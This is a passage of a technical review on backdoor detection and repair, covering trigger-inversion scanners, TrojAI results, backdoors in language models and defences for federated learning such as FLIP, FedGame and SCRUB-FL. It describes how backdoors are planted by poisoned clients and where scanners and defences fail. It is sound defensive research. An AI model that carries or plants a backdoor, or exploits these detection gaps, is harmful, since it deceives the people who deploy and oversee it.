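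FeatureRE looks for the trigger's effect inside the network, where it may be more constant than in the pixels. It divides the network at the last convolutional layer. Write a for an image's activations at that layer and B for the rest of the network. FeatureRE searches for a mask m over the activations and a transformation F of the image that minimise

ℓ( B( (1 − m)·a + m·t ), target class )

where t is the average activation under the mask when the network receives transformed images. This is the stamping formula from Neural Cleanse, applied to activations instead of pixels. F is itself a neural network, so it can warp or recolour an image as well as add a patch.

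Three limits guide the search:

- The transformed image must stay close to the original.
- The activations under the mask must be nearly the same for every transformed image.
- The mask may normally cover only 5% of the activations.

The second limit is FeatureRE's main idea. Suppose a filter raises one neuron's activation to about 9 on every picture, while the other neurons still vary with the picture. The filtered pictures then all lie on a plane in the space of activations, even though their pixels have nothing in common. FeatureRE flags the model if inserting the reconstructed activations makes it classify more than 80% of images as the target class.

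The same mask can help repair the model. When Wang, Mei and colleagues reversed the sign of the activations under it, the average attack success rate fell from 96.76% to 0.26% and accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

FeatureRE instead assumes that the network keeps the trigger's features separate from ordinary ones. When its developers trained backdoors to break this separation, the share of models it classified correctly fell to 65%. Those backdoored models were also less accurate on clean images, at 87.36% compared with 94.34% for models with ordinary patch backdoors. FeatureRE also needs about ten clean images per class, and its accuracy dropped sharply with fewer.

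Other repairs extend the search to the kinds of input the trigger uses. Some backdoors in vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, need one trigger in the picture and another in the text, so a search for either one alone is likely to fail. Reese and colleagues report that TIJO, which searches for both together, raised the AUC for models with these backdoors from 0.6 to 0.92.

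Backdoors with filter triggers were easier to detect in the September 2022 TrojAI round, where detection accuracy was more than 20% lower for backdoored models without a filter trigger. Some of the detectors analysed weights, so a filter may leave clear traces in a model even when its exact form is hard to reconstruct.

A separate competition in 2024 tested whether people could recognise reconstructed triggers. The organisers planted 16 backdoors in one ImageNet network and asked 100 people to identify each trigger from eight options. One method, FEUD, searches for a trigger and then uses an image generator to make it clearer. With FEUD's reconstructions, people identified the four patch triggers correctly 59% of the time on average, but the four triggers that changed an image's style only 12.5% of the time, the same rate as guessing.

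### Backdoors that affect only some classes

A search that averages over images of all classes can miss a source-specific backdoor, whose trigger works on images of only one class. Qiu and colleagues say that most defences, including Neural Cleanse and ABS, don't work against these backdoors, and they left them out of their tests.

FeatureRE searches each pair of source and target classes separately, which makes the scan longer. Wang, Mei and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10 models whose trigger changed each class to the next one. Every class in such a model is the target for images from one other class, so an outlier test has no clean class to compare with. FeatureRE avoids this problem by comparing each success rate with a fixed threshold instead of with the other classes. It found nine of ten backdoored models and flagged one of ten clean ones.

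The TrojAI results also suggest that trigger inversion can detect source-specific backdoors, whose triggers change one particular class into another. The February 2021 round included such backdoors, and the Purdue and SRI teams still reached AUCs of 0.90 and 0.93. Those figures cover the whole round, so they do not show how well the teams did on source-specific backdoors alone.

### Searches that give different answers

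A scan is hard to act on if repeating it can change the verdict. The best evidence on whether repeated scans agree is still the ABS developers' finding that Neural Cleanse's result on one model changed with the random seed. Qiu and colleagues report only one anomaly index per model, so their study does not show how much the index varies between scans.

TopoTrigger, by the SRI team, collects several candidate triggers for each model by repeating the search and rewarding patterns that differ from those already found. It also favours patterns with few separate pieces over scattered specks. A classifier then uses the shape, colour and success rate of all the candidates to predict whether the model has a backdoor. According to Reese and colleagues, TopoTrigger clearly outperformed other published methods on two TrojAI rounds. But the classifier has to be trained on labelled clean and backdoored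 models, and its accuracy rose by about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in their number.

A search also finds the trigger more easily when the model responds to slightly altered versions of it. The Indiana team found that backdoored models usually do, which lets gradient descent improve a rough pattern gradually until it works. If only the exact trigger works, the search has little to guide it and can settle on a different pattern.

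Object detectors with such exacting triggers posed this problem in TrojAI. ODSCAN, the Purdue team's scanner for these models, narrows its search by trying only polygons. Its reconstructed triggers still often worked only 50% to 70% of the time, and natural patterns in clean detectors can also work more than 50% of the time. ODSCAN therefore also checks how confident the detector is. On 304 clean and 290 backdoored detectors, it averaged 94% accuracy, compared with 61% for scanners adapted from image classification.

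### Models without a trigger

Repairing the search, improving its settings or giving it more computing time cannot help when a model has no trigger to find. This is true of the models in CLEAR that misclassify only particular images. GangSweep, Neural Cleanse and ABS all missed these models. The test was independent for Neural Cleanse and ABS, but not for GangSweep. The misclassified image is unlikely to be among the clean images that a scanner uses. Even if it were one of 1,000, its wrong label would change a success rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

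### Poor settings or a poor method?

A scanner can give bad results because of how its threshold was set. Yao, a developer of Neural Cleanse, warned that users may need to recalibrate its threshold for a new system. Qiu and colleagues used the standard threshold of 2 for every network. A higher threshold might have cleared the two clean road-sign models that Neural Cleanse flagged, and a lower one might have caught some of the five backdoored models it missed. But the gap between clean and backdoored models shrank in the deeper networks, which makes them harder to separate with any threshold. A user checking a single model also has no clean counterpart to calibrate on.

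TABOR's poor results may also be due to how it was tested. Wang, Mei and colleagues used the default settings from the original papers, whereas TABOR's developers had tuned its weights by hand for each kind of data. Ten images per class may also have been too few, since the ABS paper showed that Neural Cleanse, whose search is similar, did much worse with few images. But TABOR did well on patches with the same number of images, so its failures on filters and warping probably have more to do with the kind of trigger than with the settings.

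Reese and colleagues found that the suspect model's learning rate, batch size and number of training epochs also affected how well detectors worked, but not always in the same way. In the February 2021 round, backdoored models with lower accuracy were harder to detect, whereas in September 2022 the models that detectors misjudged most often had higher accuracy. The researchers could analyse only about 300 of some 900 million possible combinations of settings in the earlier round, so conclusions about any one setting are uncertain.

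Teams spent much of their effort tuning detectors for each round, and many detectors overfitted to their training models. The evaluators tried to measure progress between rounds by running older image detectors on the September 2022 models. A software update had left the older detectors unable to load the new models, so no direct comparison was possible.

### Language models

Trigger reconstruction works for some language models, but mostly under narrow conditions. *CSO-LLM* tested models that sort text into a fixed set of classes. On a seven-topic task, its token search found nine or ten of every ten backdoored models, flagged one of ten clean ones, and recovered 55 of 60 tokens from a three-word trigger. In another test, it found none of ten models whose trigger was two strongly positive words, because the search penalises words typical of the target class. The paper leaves free-form answers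 to future work. For these, the Purdue team's BAIT searches for the attacker's chosen response instead of the trigger. It tries each token as the start of a hidden response and checks whether the model continues with unusual certainty. Reese and colleagues report that BAIT separated clean and backdoored models perfectly in the April 2024 TrojAI round, but the test had only 12 models. Four leading detectors from that round did less well when the triggers worked less reliably, and the worst result was close to guessing. In the October 2024 round, on models trained to follow instructions, every entry had an AUC below 0.6. Backdoors in language models may also use some of the same parts of the model as normal behaviour. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied triggers that make a model switch languages, focusing on attention heads, the components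 that pass information between words. Of the ten heads most involved in processing the trigger, three to six were also among the ten that matter most for the output language.

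## Scanning a federated model round after round

Federated learning trains one model on the data of many clients, such as phones or hospitals, without collecting the data in one place. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The server sends the current combined model to some or all of the clients.
2. Each client trains the model on its own images.
3. Each client returns its new weights, or only their difference from the weights it received, which is its update.
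4. The server averages the results into a new combined model.

In the usual average, clients with more images count for more:

w(t+1) = Σᵢ (nᵢ / n) · wᵢ(t)

Here wᵢ(t) stands for the weights that client i returns in round t, nᵢ is the number of images it has, and n is the total number across all clients in the round. The server never sees the images, so a malicious client can poison some of its own and train a backdoor into its update. Averaging dilutes one client's changes, but the same client may take part again in later rounds.

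Neural Cleanse, TABOR, ABS and GangSweep were tested on models that had stopped changing. A federated model changes every round, so a clean result applies only to the version that was scanned.

### Three places to run a scan

The server can scan the clients' models individually before combining them. A positive result then points to a particular client, and the server can leave out that client's update. The backdoor should also be easier to find before averaging dilutes it.

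Secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that lets the server learn the sum of the updates but not the individual ones, rules this out. It helps protect privacy, because weights can reveal private information about the training data, as Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2022) point out in *FLIP*. Defences that filter out individual clients usually need a system without secure aggregation. Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022) assume such a system for their method in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, although they say that extra cryptographic tools could remove this assumption.

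Scanning the combined model is compatible with secure aggregation, and any client that receives the model can do it too. The scan can reveal a backdoor, its target class and a candidate trigger, but not who planted the backdoor.

The third option is to scan the model once, after training ends. The owner can then repair or reject the model, but it is too late to exclude the malicious clients, and the scan does not show when the backdoor entered.

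### FLIP: honest clients search for triggers

FLIP runs trigger inversion at the clients, which have clean images and receive the combined model anyway. The server does not inspect anyone's update, so the method should work with secure aggregation. An honest client does the following in each round it joins:

1. It searches the combined model for small masks and patterns that turn images of one class into another, using the same stamping formula and size penalty as Neural Cleanse.
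2. It stamps these candidate triggers on its images, keeps the correct labels, and trains on the stamped and clean images together.
3. It returns the new weights, which the server averages as usual.

This is essentially the unlearning that Neural Cleanse used for repair, repeated in every round. When the model is in use, FLIP also rejects any image whose highest class probability is below a threshold of 0.3 or 0.4, depending on the data. Because the clients never decide whether a backdoor exists, a natural trigger leads to extra training instead of a false alarm.

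Searching every pair of classes would take too long, so a client first runs one search per target class. It records how much the loss changes for each source class, as a rough measure of that class's distance from the target. It then concentrates on distant pairs, where training can lengthen the shortcut most. The client stores these distances and reuses them the next time the server selects it.

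Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 clients, with six honest and four malicious ones in each round. The attacks began after the model had converged, because poisoning from the first round tends to keep accuracy low. Each malicious client took part only once in the single-round attacks, while the continuous attacks had malicious clients in every round. They measured the results after at least 60 rounds of attack. One of their datasets, Fashion-MNIST, contains small pictures of clothing.

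| Data | Attack | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, FLIP | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, FLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Single-round | 97.55% | 96.05% | 80.12% | 0.13% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Single-round | 81.01% | 78.20% | 96.72% | 3.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | Single-round | 77.52% | 73.41% | 80.46% | 7.83% |
| MNIST | Continuous | 98.71% | 96.62% | 100% | 1.93% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Continuous | 80.35% | 72.99% | 99.99% | 17.65% |
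| CIFAR-10 | Continuous | 77.83% | 71.28% | 84.73% | 22.90% |

Against single-round attacks, several defences that only change how the server combines updates did about as well as FLIP and lost less accuracy. FLIP has an advantage against continuous attacks, but Zhang and colleagues overstate it when they write that every existing defence failed there. Krum, which favours updates that lie close to the others, cut attack success on MNIST to 0.14% and had higher accuracy than FLIP. On Fashion-MNIST the two were close. Krum clearly failed only on CIFAR-10, where its accuracy fell to 40.29%. The paper gives two figures for the success rate of continuous attacks against FLIP on CIFAR-10, 22.90% in the main results and 17.27% in an appendix.

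Both the training on stamped images and the rejection of uncertain answers contribute to the result. In the continuous attacks, removing either one left much higher attack success rates:

| Data | Rejection only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 51.75% | 22.35% | 1.93% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 98.53% | 30.67% | 17.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.13% | 52.47% | 22.90% |

On CIFAR-10, the trained model therefore still gives the attacker's answer for about half of the triggered images, and the threshold rejects many of these because the model's confidence in them is low. A higher threshold also rejects more clean images. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 on MNIST lowered attack success from 1.93% to 0.91%, but accuracy fell from 96.62% to 88.86%.

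Zhang and colleagues also tested FLIP on CIFAR-10 with ABS in place of its own search. In each round, clients used ABS to reconstruct the ten most likely triggers and trained against them. Under continuous attack, the attack success rate was 22.38% and accuracy was 74.90%. Under single-round attacks, the success rate was 8.00% and accuracy was 74.14%. ABS matched FLIP's own search and lost slightly less accuracy. The test used ABS only to supply triggers for training, so it does not show how often ABS would correctly flag a federated model. No published study appears to have run TABOR or GangSweep repeatedly on a federated model.

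### What FLIP's proof covers

Zhang and colleagues prove a guarantee for a simple case with one honest client, one malicious client and a model with a single layer. Let Δz_k be the amount by which the defence changes the model's output for class k on an image, and let y be the class used to calculate the loss. The change in the loss then lies between

(smallest Δz_k) − Δz_y  and  (largest Δz_k) − Δz_y

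Suppose the defence lowers the target class's output by 2 on a triggered image and leaves the other outputs unchanged. With the target class as y, the change in loss is between 0 and 2, so the model does not become more likely to give the attacker's answer.

By a second theorem, the lower limit is at least zero if the reconstructed trigger is close enough to the real one. But the lower limit can never be above zero, because the smallest change cannot exceed Δz_y. The theorem therefore guarantees that the defence will not strengthen the backdoor by this measure, but not that the defence will weaken it. In practice, a user cannot check whether the reconstruction is close enough, because that depends on the real trigger.

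The experiments support the weaker claim that trigger quality matters. Under single-round attacks on CIFAR-10, training against randomly shaped triggers left the attack success rate at about 81%, no better than no defence. Training against FLIP's reconstructed triggers reduced it to 7.83%, and the real trigger would have reduced it to 2.64%.

### FedGame: the server tests every client with one trigger

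Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *FedGame*, run trigger inversion at the server. Each round has four steps after the clients return their updates:

1. The server averages all the updates into a provisional model.
2. It runs Neural Cleanse on this model to obtain a candidate trigger and a suspected target class.
3. It stamps the trigger on its own clean images and runs each client's model on them.
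4. It calculates a "genuine score" for each client and uses the scores as weights in the final average.

The score is

pᵢ = 1 − share of stamped images that client i's model assigns to the suspected class

If the trigger works on 95% of images in one client's model and 12% in another's, the scores are 0.05 and 0.88. If these were the only two clients, the first client's update would make up about 5% of the average. The server needs only one trigger search per round for any number of clients, but it has to see each client's model, so FedGame as described does not work with secure aggregation.

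Jia and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which the attackers can also adjust their strategy. Their main tests had ten clients, six of them malicious, and ran for 200 rounds. They compared FedGame with FLTrust, which gives more weight to an update if it resembles one the server calculated from its own clean images. The table gives attack success rates when malicious clients enlarged their updates to outweigh the honest ones. "Even" means all clients had a similar mix of classes.

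| Data | Class mix | No defence | FLTrust | FedGame, images from the same task | FedGame, images from another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Even | 99.99% | 16.01% | 9.72% | 9.68% |
| MNIST | Uneven | 99.99% | 19.61% | 10.42% | 10.88% |
| CIFAR-10 | Even | 99.80% | 99.46% | 8.92% | 9.24% |
| CIFAR-10 | Uneven | 99.92% | 99.82% | 11.76% | 12.03% |

A rate near 10% is close to the best possible result here. Models trained without attackers scored between 8.39% and 9.73%, probably because the calculation includes images that belong to the target class. FLIP's lower figures therefore do not mean it removed backdoors more completely.

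With an even mix of classes, FedGame reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 74.81%, from 81.08% for an unattacked model. Part of this loss may be unavoidable, because a server that ignores six of ten clients also loses their clean data. On MNIST, accuracy fell by only about half a percentage point.

Many federated defences rely on most clients being honest, but FedGame evaluates each client's model by its behaviour rather than its similarity to the majority. On MNIST, it kept the attack success rate at 9.84% even with 80% of clients malicious, compared with 99.95% for FLTrust. A large malicious group may even help the trigger search, because it strengthens the backdoor in the provisional model.

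Neural Cleanse still returns a pattern when the model has no backdoor, and a natural trigger could work better on some honest clients' models than on others. The clients whose models are more affected would then lose influence. Jia and colleagues do not report FedGame's accuracy in training runs without attackers, so the size of this effect is unknown.

They also prove that the final weights stay within a certain distance of those FedGame would have produced without an attack. This limit tightens as the malicious clients poison less of their data. But the proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which curves upwards in every direction and has a single lowest point. Deep networks do not have such a loss, so the guarantee does not cover the networks they tested.

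### Too few clean images and uneven classes

A server in federated learning may have no clean images. Federated learning is meant to keep data with the clients, so the server should not collect images from them. According to *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark of federated attacks and defences, methods that need data at the server may violate the privacy guarantee.

FedGame's results suggest that the server doesn't need many images, or images from the same task. When the server had 1%, 2% or 5% as many images as the clients, the attack success rate was 9.71%, 12.38% and 9.75%, respectively. The defense also worked when the server used pictures of clothing for the digit model and road signs for the CIFAR-10 model. This makes sense for a trigger that works whatever else the image shows. A source-specific backdoor could be harder to find this way, since none of the unrelated images would belong to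 the source class.

Searching for triggers at the clients avoids the server's shortage of data, but each client has only its own mix of classes. In FLIP, a client needs more than five images of a class to search for triggers that make the model misclassify that class. If it has enough images of only one class in a pair, it searches only for triggers from that class to the other and leaves the reverse direction to clients with different data.

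The measured effect of uneven data is small. Zhang and colleagues varied the MNIST data mix from very uneven to fairly even, and FLIP's results against single-round attacks changed only slightly. In FedGame's CIFAR-10 tests, uneven data raised the attack success rate by about three percentage points, but it also raised the rate for a model without attackers by more than one point.

The effect on false alarms is still unsettled. A client with mostly pictures of ships may return a model that favours "ship", which could make that class unusually easy to reach without any backdoor. FLIP and FedGame do not classify models as clean or backdoored, so their tests cannot show how often an outlier test would raise such a false alarm.

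### Backdoors that grow, fade or return

A backdoor that is too weak to find in one round may become strong enough to use later. In an experiment from *Federated Art Chase* (2026), a backdoor's success rate rose from 27.31% in round 40 to 31.27% in round 50, the final round. The clients trained only the last part of the network, which probably slowed the attack.

Such a backdoor poses much the same problem for Neural Cleanse as a source-specific one. If the planted trigger works on only 31% of images, the search has to enlarge the mask to get the rest misclassified, and the target class may no longer stand out. This follows from how the search works, but none of these federated studies measured how strong a backdoor has to be before Neural Cleanse flags it.

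Even a small group of attackers can succeed if training lasts long enough. Wang, Hayase and colleagues trained a model on handwritten characters for 12,000 rounds, with 3% of the clients in each round malicious. They compared defences that filter clients, limit the size of updates or add noise. Each defence removed most of the malicious contribution in a single round, but some always got through, and the attack success rate eventually approached 100% against all of them. They call this backdoor leakage. They did not test a defence based on trigger inversion, and the tests of FLIP and FedGame were far shorter, so it is unknown whether either would keep working for that long.

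The speed of the attack depends on how many clients are malicious. When 3% were malicious, the model in the same experiment reached 99% accuracy while the backdoor still worked on at most 1% of images. When 25% were, the model learned the backdoor faster than its main task. An early scan could therefore be useful at 25% but pointless at 3%.

A backdoor's strength can also jump from one round to the next because the server picks clients at random. Ali, Nepal and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Guided Stateful Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Deep Learning*, found that attack success rose suddenly in rounds where malicious clients outnumbered clean ones. They typically assume that 45% of all clients are malicious. If a server drew ten clients from a large pool with that share, malicious clients would be the majority in about 26% of rounds.

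Evidence that backdoors fade is weaker. On MNIST, when Zhang and colleagues kept FLIP's rejection threshold but removed its training on stamped images, continuous attacks succeeded 51.75% of the time, compared with 100% without any defence. They suggest that honest clients' ordinary training made the model forget part of the backdoor. But the threshold also rejects some triggered images, so the test can't show how much of the drop came from forgetting. In the single-round attacks without a defence, the backdoors still worked on 80–97% of images when measured at least 60 rounds after the attack began.

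### Repeating an uncertain test

A scan can give different answers for the same model. The ABS paper reports that this happened when Neural Cleanse's random seed was changed. Repeating a scan can catch a backdoor that an earlier scan missed. If each scan had a 60% chance of finding a backdoor and the scans were independent, three scans would all miss it only 6.4% of the time. But false alarms also accumulate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 1% of clean models would raise about ten false alarms in 1,000 rounds with a clean model.

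Successive scans are not fully independent because the model changes only a little between rounds. A natural trigger from the training data, such as the antlers ABS found, could cause repeated alarms. An alarm that persists for many rounds is therefore not necessarily better evidence of an attack than a single alarm.

When Jia and colleagues cut FedGame's trigger search from 100 steps to 20, the attack success rate rose only to 13.23%. Replacing Neural Cleanse with FeatureRE, which looks for a trigger's effect inside the network, gave a rate of 10.36%. FedGame can tolerate an inaccurate trigger because the trigger only has to work better on malicious clients' models than on honest ones. A scanner that judges the combined model can't make this comparison between clients. Neither the FedGame paper nor the FLIP paper reports how much the result varies when a scanner inspects the same federated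 model several times.

Participants who know that the same check runs every round may adapt to it, so tests against attackers who ignore the check can overstate how well it protects the model.

### The cost over 1,000 rounds

Scanning a single model is already slow, and repeated scanning multiplies the time. GangSweep reports 653 seconds per scan for Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10. At that rate, scanning ten clients' models in each of 1,000 rounds, for example, would take about 76 days if the scans ran one after another.

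| What the server scans | Number of scans | Time without parallel hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Each client's model in every round | 10,000 | 76 days |
| The combined model in every round | 1,000 | 7.6 days |
| The finished model | 1 | 11 minutes |

At the same rate, scanning the combined model after every round of a 12,000-round run would take 91 days. For a 1,000-round run, ten machines could scan ten clients' models at once and cut the time from 76 days to 7.6. But extra machines cannot scan several rounds at once if the server waits for each result before starting the next round. Scanning the combined model only every tenth round of the 1,000-round run would take about 18 hours, but would leave nine out of ten versions unchecked.

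FedGame saves time by searching for a trigger only once per round, then running each client's model on images stamped with it. Jia and colleagues report 0.148 seconds per client per round on an Nvidia 2080 Ti, which comes to about 25 minutes for ten clients over 1,000 rounds. This probably excludes the trigger search, which would take most of the time.

Another way to save time is to continue an earlier search. *Harmless Backdoor-based Client-side Watermarking in Federated Learning* (2024) spreads the steps of one mask-and-pattern search over many rounds. Each round starts from the previous round's mask and pattern, so the whole training run needs about as many steps as one full search per client. The method also searches only a small part of the network. It looks for backdoors that clients add as harmless watermarks. For malicious backdoors, starting from the last result could carry a wrong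 pattern forward, though this is untested.

FLIP moves the computation to the clients, which may be phones with much less computing power than a server. Zhang and colleagues give no running times.

### Cleaning the model after training

*SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, June 2026) describes a defence that gathers information during training but leaves the repair until the end. Each client examines its own training images in two ways. It looks for images whose internal features lie unusually far along the direction in which their class varies most, and it splits each class into two groups by their activations and treats the smaller group as suspicious.

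The client trains a small generator to imitate the suspicious images and sends the generator's weights to the server, along with its normal update. The server averages the generators. Once the classifier has converged, the server uses the averaged generator to produce 1,000 artificial images and retrains the classifier to minimise

3 × L_forget + L_preserve

L_forget is small when the classifier gives every class the same probability on the artificial images, and L_preserve is small when the classifier labels 500 clean images correctly. SCRUB-FL tries to learn what the triggered images look like from the clients that hold them, whereas FLIP and FedGame search the classifier for a trigger.

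Wehbi and colleagues simulated 100 clients, with 20 taking part in each round. Training ran for 300 rounds on CIFAR-10 and 200 on road signs. Between 20% and 40% of clients were malicious. Some attacks used one trigger, some used several triggers with different target classes, and some needed several triggers to appear together. The researchers also ran Neural Cleanse for comparison, but only on the finished model. The table shows averages over all the attacks.

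| Defence | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-10, attack success | Road signs, accuracy | Road signs, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.67% | 98.39% | 96.18% | 99.08% |
| Neural Cleanse with unlearning | 66.98% | 12.70% | 37.26% | 8.62% |
| SCRUB-FL | 77.88% | 4.04% | 91.23% | 3.88% |

Neural Cleanse removed most of the backdoors but severely reduced the road-sign model's accuracy. The original Neural Cleanse paper reported losing only a few percentage points of accuracy on road signs, so the poor result may be due as much to the settings or the amount of clean data in this comparison as to federated training. Results also varied by attack. With one trigger and 40% of clients malicious, more than 36% of triggered CIFAR-10 images were still classified as the target class.

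SCRUB-FL assumes that malicious clients follow the protocol, including training a generator on their own suspicious images. This is a strong assumption because these clients supply much of the information about the trigger. Honest clients add noise because splitting a class into two groups always produces a smaller group, even when no image contains a trigger. The server also needs some clean images. Wehbi and colleagues took the 500 reference images from the test set, which would slightly inflate the measured accuracy if they also used those images for testing.

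Repairing the model only once, after training, avoids repeated trigger searches, although clients still have to train their generators in every round. It also leaves the backdoor in place until training stops, and for some federated models training never stops.

### When training never ends

Wang, Hayase and colleagues designed a defence called shadow learning for models that need continual updates because their data change. They ruled out trigger identification, arguing that it needs the raw training data. FLIP, from the same year, avoids that objection by searching for triggers at the clients.

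Shadow learning trains two models. The backbone learns from every client in every round and may well acquire the backdoor. The shadow model learns only from clients that pass a filter, and its training stops early, before the backdoor can build up. The backbone classifies each image first, and the shadow model's prediction replaces the backbone's only when the backbone predicts the suspected target class.

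When the data for the target class change, the server discards the shadow model and trains a new one from scratch, which also removes any backdoor that has begun to enter the old one. On handwritten characters, shadow learning cut attack success by 95–99%, while accuracy fell by no more than half a percentage point. The basic version requires the defender to know the target class. If the defender doesn't know it, the server has to train a separate shadow model for each class it suspects.

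Ali and colleagues keep a record of each client's behaviour over time. In every round, their server provisionally averages the updates and computes small changes to about 50 clean images that push the provisional model towards giving them all the same answer. It then tries the changed images on each client's model. Backdoored models tend to give more uniform and confident answers, so the server can use this to choose between two groups of clients. It admits a client only if its record is also good.

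This resembles trigger inversion, but it takes a single gradient step instead of a full search and does not produce a trigger that a person could inspect. It also worked with CIFAR-10 pictures when the model classified road signs. In the worst case, accuracy was 5% below the best result of any defence.

Other methods also use evidence from many rounds. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) describes FedMAST, which combines seven kinds of evidence about clients' updates and needs no trusted images at the server. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026), by the group behind SCRUB-FL, gives each client a reputation, rewards honest participation and penalises malicious behaviour. *Client-Side Patching against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) is closer to FLIP, because its clients repeatedly search the combined model for candidate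 triggers during training and patch the weaknesses they find.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run Neural Cleanse, TABOR, ABS or GangSweep on a federated model over many rounds, so the measured results come mainly from FedGame, which ran Neural Cleanse for 200 rounds, and from FLIP's single test with ABS.
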